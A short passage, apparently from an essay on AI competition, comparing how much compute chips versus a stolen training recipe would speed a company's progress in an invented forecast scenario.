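Even so, Moonshot's forecast suggests that chips matter at least as much as the recipe. In the invented case, a company with enough chips saves between 3 and 6.5 months by stealing the recipe. Losing enough of those chips to add 6 months to the work would cancel most or all of that saving.
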